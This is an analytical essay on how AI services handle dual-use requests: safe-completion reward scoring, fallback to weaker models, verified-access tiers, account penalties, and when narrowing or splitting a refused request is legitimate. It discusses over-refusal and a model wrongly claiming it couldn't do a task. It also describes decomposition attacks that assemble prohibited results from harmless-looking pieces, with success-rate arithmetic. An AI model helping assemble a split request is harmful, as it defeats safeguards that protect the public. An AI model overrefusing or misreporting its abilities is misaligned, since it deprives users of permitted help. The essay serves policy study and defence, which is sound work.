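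The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example answers written with the policy at hand. Each example answers in full, gives general guidance without practical instructions, or refuses with a reason and some alternatives. In the second, the model writes its own answers, and two other models score each one from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is

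r = h × s

An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. With invented scores for a dual-use request, the rewards might look like this:

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full practical detail | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

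Because the scores are multiplied, extra helpfulness raises the total less when the answer is less safe, and not at all when s is 0. If the scores were added instead, extra helpfulness would raise the total equally for dangerous and harmless answers.

OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The score used to depend on whether the user wanted instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is therefore acceptable. But if the user states a harmful aim, the model should refuse even information it would otherwise give.

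Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and used AI graders to score the answers. They compared two versions of a small model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. On dual-use prompts, the small model gave safe answers more often with the new training, and GPT-5 gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3.

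Human reviewers then judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had written them or seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model: judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Small model: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the small model was as safe as before and gained about half a point on a four-point helpfulness scale. GPT-5's failures were also milder than o3's. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe biology answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

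The helpfulness results are weaker evidence about legitimate users than they seem. The AI graders found the largest gain, more than one point, on malicious prompts, and only small gains on benign and dual-use prompts. On their scale, a flat refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point without doing any of the task.

The graders also rated helpfulness only for answers they had judged safe, so o3's helpfulness average left out any complete answer that broke the policy, even if the person had a good reason to ask. A licensed fireworks professional would have got more from o3 than from GPT-5. The policy withholds the detail from everyone, so this isn't an over-refusal, but the professional still doesn't get it.

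Partial answers help with requests that combine several tasks. The model could give the administrator her warning signs even if it won't write the notice. A separate classifier can prevent a partial answer by blocking the request before the model responds. In OpenAI's example, someone asks GPT-5.5 for a program that exploits a known software flaw. The service may flag the whole chat, or the model may decline to write the program and offer tools for finding affected systems.

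### Does leaving out detail limit the total?

Yuan and colleagues score each answer alone and don't test what several answers add up to. Suppose the service limits detail by refusing to reveal any digit of the four-digit code, but still answers any yes-or-no question about it. Each answer now reveals at most one bit instead of 3.32, so the attacker needs 14 questions instead of four, but he still gets the code.

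Suppose the service will only say whether each digit of a four-digit code is odd or even. After one answer about each digit, 625 codes are still possible, and further questions don't reduce that number. The total information a user can get is limited because the service withholds the same detail every time, whatever the question.

Safe completions can set such a ceiling only if the model recognises the restricted subject every time it comes up. When a task is divided well, each piece looks harmless, so a detailed answer gets a safety score close to 1 and the reward favours giving as much detail as possible.

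Tests of splitting suggest that this happens. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, rarely answered the biology questions directly but still helped a small model score well above chance on them. In the test by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.2's combined answers produced competitive results despite many partial refusals. Leaving out detail makes a single mistake less harmful, but there is no good evidence that it limits what a patient user can collect.

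### Passing the request to a weaker model

Fallback rests on the assumption that a weaker model's answers can do less damage. Which model takes over depends on the subject. Anthropic uses these routes for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026:

| What the classifier flags | Which model answers instead |
|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Claude Opus 5 |
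| Some work on building advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | None |

Opus 5 can replace the newer model in biology because Anthropic considers it less capable of long research projects that could create serious risks. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 itself has a fallback, so whether a model is the safer choice or the restricted one depends on the subject.

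Anthropic's apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off, and they show a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who use Claude in their own programs have to set up fallback themselves. They can name up to three models to try in order, or let Anthropic choose the replacement.

After a switch, the app stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. In the version for developers, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. This avoids attempts that the classifier would probably block again. Anthropic stores the model's name and a hash (a short code calculated from the conversation so far), but not the messages.

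Sticky routing can make one false alarm affect many harmless questions. Suppose a conversation has 20 questions, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. If the service switched models only for the blocked questions, the weaker model would answer 1% of them on average. With sticky routing it answers about 10%, because every question after the first false alarm also goes to it. This difference is smaller if the blocked text would have set off the classifier on each later turn anyway.

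Falling back to a weaker model doesn't reduce the number of false alarms, but it makes most of them less disruptive. It protects less well against missed harm than a refusal does. If a block comes halfway through an answer that the service is sending as the model writes it, the weaker model continues from the stronger one's text, which the user has already read.

Anthropic sets each model's safeguards in line with that model's capability. But a user may get some parts of a task from the strong model and the rest from the weak one. Suppose a prohibited task has four parts, the strong model gets each right 90% of the time, and the weak one 50%. If the results are independent, the chances of getting all four are:

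- 66% if the strong model answers everything;
- 36% if the weak model answers only one blocked part;
- 6% if the weak model answers everything;
- 0% if the service refuses one part and the attacker can't get it elsewhere.

Testing the weak model alone would find the 6% risk but miss the 36%. Sticky routing brings the risk closer to 6% when the block comes early in a conversation. Jones and colleagues showed in experiments that such mixtures can work, but their weak models had no effective safeguards, while Anthropic's fallback models have their own classifiers.

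Anthropic's pages on fallback don't report any test of combining answers from different models. The closest evidence is the company's own estimate, from a single case, that the weaker models gave the bird-flu researcher only limited uplift.

### Fewer restrictions for verified users

When the text of a request can't show who is asking, the service can check the person's identity and relax its filters for people it has approved. The rules differ between security work and biology.

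Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals on a paid plan can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. This tier covers work such as malware analysis and incident response, which the 2024 models often refused to help students with in the cyber-defence competition. Only organisations can apply for the two higher tiers. Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, and requires background checks and evidence of professional work. A small testing firm might need a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent client reference. Specialized Access covers tests on systems like power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

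OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key (a small physical device for logging in). The programme is closed to anyone under 18 and isn't available in every region. Blue reduces refusals on some models, but only Red reduces them on GPT-6 Astra.

Access to such tools has widened quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an approach that Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted with OpenAI's. By late 2026, independent researchers could apply for newer Mythos models through Defense Access. Both companies warn that approved users may still have requests blocked.

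In biology, applicants need more than a passport and a hardware key. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives organisations access to its most capable models for their own research. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of the applicant's affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* covers a separate family of specialised models. Organisations with a business agreement can apply for these models, and laboratories at US universities can apply under their own plan. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says eligible organisations worldwide can now get access.

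These rules leave out biologists who work alone or pay for their own account. The virologist whose question about acidity was blocked says in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that their university in Taiwan has no institutional account and no budget for one. A doctoral student in the United States had already given OpenAI identification but couldn't apply as an individual, and proposed a yearly check based on academic records and publications. Nobody has verified these reports, but they are consistent with the published rules. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

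A service has reason to ask for an institution as well as a name, because an institution can provide supervision that someone working alone can't. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), an academic proposal modelled on banks' checks against money laundering, would have research institutions vouch for their members and take responsibility for vetting them. OpenAI's terms similarly require controls against misuse by insiders, notice of any misuse within 24 hours, and a named person to oversee the access. But requiring an institution also excludes people because their university is poor or in the wrong country, which is weak evidence of whether they are dangerous.

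Suppose 1,000 biologists each send one request, and a filter wrongly blocks 30% of the requests. If 700 of the biologists get verified access and their rate falls to 3%, false blocks drop from 300 to 111, or by 63%. That average improvement can hide the fact that nothing has changed for the other 300 biologists, who now receive 90 of the 111 blocks.

Verification reduces missed harm only if approved users behave as promised. *Know Your Scientist* argues that identity checks without monitoring can't detect gradual misuse, and proposes adding output screening and long-term monitoring. Anthropic requires most members of its cyber programme to let it keep their data for this purpose, so these members trade some privacy for fewer blocks.

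An approved customer could also pass answers on to others. OpenAI therefore forbids resale and use on behalf of outside customers. Anthropic allows security firms to serve clients if Anthropic has approved the service, but the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Clients can't question the model or see its raw answers, which makes it harder for them to get a refused request answered piece by piece through the firm.

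An institutional affiliation isn't enough to decide who gets access either. The suspected cases in Anthropic's threat report included research with ties to a military institute, and such an institute can confirm that its employees work there. In an October version of its help page, Anthropic says it also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

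### Warnings, suspensions and charges

A service can also let individual requests pass and act on what an account does over time. OpenAI describes such a system for developers whose products run on its models. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If these requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

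One customer's misuse could therefore get an entire product shut down. Developers can prevent this by attaching a coded identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person. At first, OpenAI may only delay that person's answers while it runs extra checks. If it is confident that the person has broken the rules, it blocks the identifier completely. These measures currently apply to suspicious biological or chemical activity.

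The delay is mild, since a harmless request still gets its full answer, but it can become tiresome. A diabetes researcher on OpenAI's forum complained that Astra paused on every turn. A block on an identifier is much harsher, because OpenAI can't currently lift it, even if it was a mistake. The block also works only if the person can't get a new identifier, and OpenAI leaves it to developers to ensure this.

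A service that warns users after a set number of flagged requests is more likely to warn a heavy user than a careful attacker. Suppose the limit is three flags in a week, and each biology question has an independent 2% chance of being flagged. A biologist who asks 200 harmless questions that week has about a 76% chance of a warning. An attacker who splits his task into ten questions that look just as harmless has about a 0.1% chance. OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, and a real system can give more weight to serious flags, but a well-divided task may not produce any serious flags.

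Such rules work better against people who repeatedly try to trick the filter. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that Anthropic removes users who consistently attempt jailbreaks. Those users leave a record of failed attempts, while many steps in a decomposition attack succeed the first time.

Charging for blocked requests also targets repeated attempts. Anthropic charges for requests that a classifier blocks before any answer appears if the subject is biology, the development of competing language models, or the model's internal reasoning, but not if it is cybersecurity. Someone who runs thousands of automated attempts to find a gap in the biology filter now pays for each failure. But these charges add little to the cost of splitting a task if the parts pass. In DecompBench, most agents refused so few of the individual parts that charging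 for each refusal would hardly have changed the attacker's bill.

When a filter wrongly blocks a biologist's request, the biologist pays for both that request and the weaker model's answer, although Anthropic refunds the cost of loading the conversation into the second model's cache. The company justifies the charge by saying that these categories have "low volumes of false positives", but it says on its help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 that they have the lowest false-positive rates.

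One of those claims can be true while the other is false. Suppose 10,000 of a million benign requests concern biology and the filter wrongly blocks 20% of them, while 300,000 concern programming and it wrongly blocks 1%. Biology then has fewer false alarms than programming, 2,000 compared with 3,000, but a biologist is 20 times as likely as a programmer to be charged for one on any given request. Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show how often this happens.

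## When is it reasonable to narrow or split a refused request?

OpenAI asks users to check a blocked request against its usage policies. If the policies allow it, they can retry with a narrower scope and only the context needed to explain the outcome they want. In security work, that means asking for a defensive result, such as a fix for a flaw, and leaving out any detail about exploiting the flaw that the fix doesn't require. In biology, it means leaving out procedural detail that the purpose doesn't require. OpenAI adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed and may not get it answered.

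Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* recommends editing the earlier message before retrying, so that the refused text doesn't set off the classifier again. Users who have turned off automatic switching can instead send the same message, unchanged, to a less capable model. This keeps the task whole, so it is often worth trying before splitting the request.

For the older Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suggested adding context about the legitimate use, while OpenAI advises including only what is necessary. A user can follow both by removing material the task doesn't need and keeping the reason for the task. The administrator can remove last year's fraudulent email from the conversation and still explain that she is training staff.

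But the fraudster can edit his message too. If he deletes a sentence about robbing the employees, the classifier receives only the new version, just as it does when the administrator deletes an old attachment.

### Narrowing and concealment

Narrowing a request removes whatever isn't necessary for the legitimate purpose, so the user gets less than they first asked for. Someone who splits a request to conceal it still wants the whole prohibited result, and arranges the questions so that the filter never evaluates them together.

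Two examples in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, help show the difference. In the October 2025 version, a user wants to build a spherical bomb and asks for its volume so that he can buy enough explosives (OpenAI, 2025). The model should refuse. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without suggesting that they want to build one, the model should answer. If the bomb builder deletes his reason and asks this narrower question in a new chat, he will probably get the number, but this is concealment because his project hasn't changed. He gains almost nothing from it, since anyone can look up the formula. OpenAI still wants the model to refuse when he states his plan, because helping would implicitly endorse it.

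People can check their own case by asking whether they would be content for the service to see all the parts together, with the true purpose stated. The administrator would be content, even if she expected the filter to refuse her again by mistake. The fraudster wouldn't be, because a filter that worked correctly would then refuse him. A service can't screen users with this question, because the fraudster would lie.

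A request can pass the test and still not be permitted. A virologist may be happy for Anthropic to read their entire project, but the company deliberately restricts much dual-use biology in Fable 5. If the virologist collects a restricted result through a series of harmless-looking questions, they have bypassed that restriction, however good their reasons. Splitting is therefore reasonable only if the policy also permits the whole, that is, if P(S, c) = 0.

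Some people have honest reasons not to show a service everything. For example, a company may not want any outside firm to hold its complete product plan. Reluctance is a warning sign only when people hold back because they expect the service would rightly refuse if it saw the whole request.

Leaving out a true fact isn't always concealment. In the study of the cyber-defence competition, models refused fewer requests after the researchers removed the signs of permission. A student who leaves out the word "authorized" to avoid a refusal hides nothing that would count against them.

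### What the administrator can ask for

The administrator can narrow her exercise by starting from what it must measure, which is how many employees clicked and how many raised the alarm. The following division is a judgement based on that purpose, not a company's rule.

| Part | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs for staff | Ask openly | Ordinary security leaflets contain them |
| Record of clicks and reports | Ask openly, once the employer has agreed to collect it | The exercise needs these figures, but they concern identifiable employees |
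| Realistic notice | Get approval for the exercise, then ask with the purpose stated | The same text could deceive people in a real fraud |
| Page that stores the passwords people type | Drop | Neither figure requires a password |
| Imitation of the employees' own bank | Drop | An invented office notice can teach the same lesson |

The administrator needs management's approval outside the chat before she sends anything to staff. Anthropic similarly requires companies' own teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. Those teams do much riskier work than an office exercise, but she also plans to deceive people who haven't agreed to it, using her employer's email system. If management hasn't approved, she should leave out the notice and ask only for the warning signs.

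The service usually can't verify her approval, but stating it truthfully still matters. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, Askell and Carlsmith argue that someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm. They also accept that context can make a harmless interpretation more or less likely even when a model can't verify it.

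She can also split the task openly by explaining the exercise at the start of a conversation and then asking for one part at a time. A filter that reads the whole conversation can still judge the parts together. If it refuses her second question, she shouldn't respond by spreading the questions over several accounts.

### What splitting costs an honest user

Separate answers may not fit together. Suppose there are 20 common warning signs of phishing. In one chat, the model lists eight of them for staff, and in another it writes a notice containing three. If both choices were random, the notice would contain an average of 1.2 signs from the list, and about 19% of the time it would contain none. In those cases, the click rate would show how staff react to signs they hadn't been taught. Real models probably choose the best-known signs more often, so the overlap should be larger, but the administrator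 would still have to check it.

She could fix this by pasting the list into her request for the notice, but that restores part of the combination the filter refused. As she adds more context to make the answers consistent, her request gets closer to the original one.

Splitting can also remove the context that makes an answer useful or safe. If the request describes the whole exercise, a model might suggest warning the help desk or adding a page that tells people who click that it was a test. It has no reason to suggest either if the request is only for an office notice. Similarly, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, since the user probably wants the whole program to work. Claude can't do this for bugs in code the user has left out.

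A monitor that checks a series of small questions together may also flag them as an attack. OpenAI's *Why was my ChatGPT prompt blocked* lists apparent attempts to circumvent the content policies among the reasons for a block. An honest user who rewords a refused question ten times may therefore give the service a new reason to refuse, regardless of the question's content.

Anthropic says it considers "a range of account trust signals" when refining its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5. It doesn't name the signals there, so users can't tell whether repeated blocks count against them.

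### When to stop

Each failed attempt is evidence that narrowing won't help. Suppose that after the first refusal, the administrator thinks it equally likely that the topic or the combination triggered the filter. If the topic did, each narrower version has a 5% chance of passing. If the combination did, each has a 60% chance. Treating the attempts as independent gives these results:

| Narrower versions refused so far | Probability that the topic is the problem | Chance that the next version passes |
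|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 2 | 85% | 13% |
| 3 | 93% | 9% |

The starting values are invented, but the chance of success falls quickly with any similar numbers. One or two honest retries are reasonable. After that, her time is usually better spent asking the company to correct the mistake, getting verified access or finding a person who can help.

A complaint makes sense when the policy clearly permits the request. If OpenAI's service repeatedly blocks benign or authorised work, the company asks users to send its support team the exact safety message, the model and product they used, the time (with time zone), the request ID if they have one, and a short description of the task. They should leave out passwords and confidential data. Anthropic has a feedback button and says reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow the safeguards. A complaint may improve the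 filter without getting the task done in time. If OpenAI has permanently closed an account, the user can ask for a review through a link in the closure email, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee they will get the account back.

Verified access is the better route when Anthropic restricts a kind of work on purpose. The company aims to decide on applications for Defense Access, the lowest tier of its cybersecurity programme, within two days. It aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed those reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Everyday secure development, such as reviewing code or fixing known problems, doesn't require the programme. Approval at any tier doesn't cover requests with a stated malicious purpose.

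The administrator may not qualify, because the programme is meant for people who regularly do security work and she is running only one exercise. Her employer's security staff are probably a better source of help. They can write the notice, check that it fits the training and make sure the company's email filter doesn't block it. A human expert is also the safer choice whenever the user can't tell whether separately written answers contradict each other, particularly in medicine or laboratory work, where missing a contradiction could hurt someone.

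### When the assistant should answer only part

When a model can fulfil only part of a request, OpenAI's Model Spec tells it to be explicit about the instruction it can't fulfil and attempt the rest. It should refuse outright only if there is no way to proceed. In one example, a user wants an advertisement for a flatmate who is fun and active, and adds that no white people should apply. The model should write the advertisement without the racial exclusion and tell the user about the omission.

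The bomb builder shouldn't get a partial answer like this. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model declines to help with the bomb but still calculates the volume. An advertisement without the exclusion still helps with a lawful search for a flatmate, but the volume is useful only for the bomb. A model can therefore answer the permitted parts of a request when they are useful for something other than the prohibited purpose. If the fraudster said he wanted to rob the employees, the model should refuse even his question about warning signs, which it would normally answer.

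When the purpose of a request is unclear and no other rule prevents an answer, OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions and help. It doesn't want the model to ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI considers scams hard to prevent through the model's behaviour, since the harm depends on how people use the text afterwards, so it relies mainly on other safeguards against them.

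Askell and Carlsmith suggest that a model that doesn't know who is asking can imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best reply for all of them. They think this may also help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. For the four-digit code, the best reply to everyone would be to withhold every digit, which the model can do without remembering the earlier questions. But the model would then also refuse people who needed one digit for a harmless reason.

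If the assistant leaves something out, it should tell the user. Otherwise, the administrator might send out an exercise with a missing part, or spend an hour rewording a request that the model would never fulfil. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be open about declining part of a task, but it doesn't have to explain why. A detailed explanation could help an attacker work out what the filter blocks, so the assistant can say "I haven't written the notice" without identifying the phrase that triggered the decision.

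*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* criticises Anthropic for initially limiting Fable's help with some AI research without telling the user. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the limits were the cause. Anthropic now lists a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models among those that visibly fall back to another model.

An assistant should also avoid saying "I can't" when it means "I won't". Anthropic gives a harmless example from an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which often claimed it couldn't draw pictures with text characters, although it could. If the administrator hears that a model can't write a notice, she may look for a more capable one, but if she hears that it won't, she knows to check the policy, show her approval to someone who can verify it, or ask her security team.
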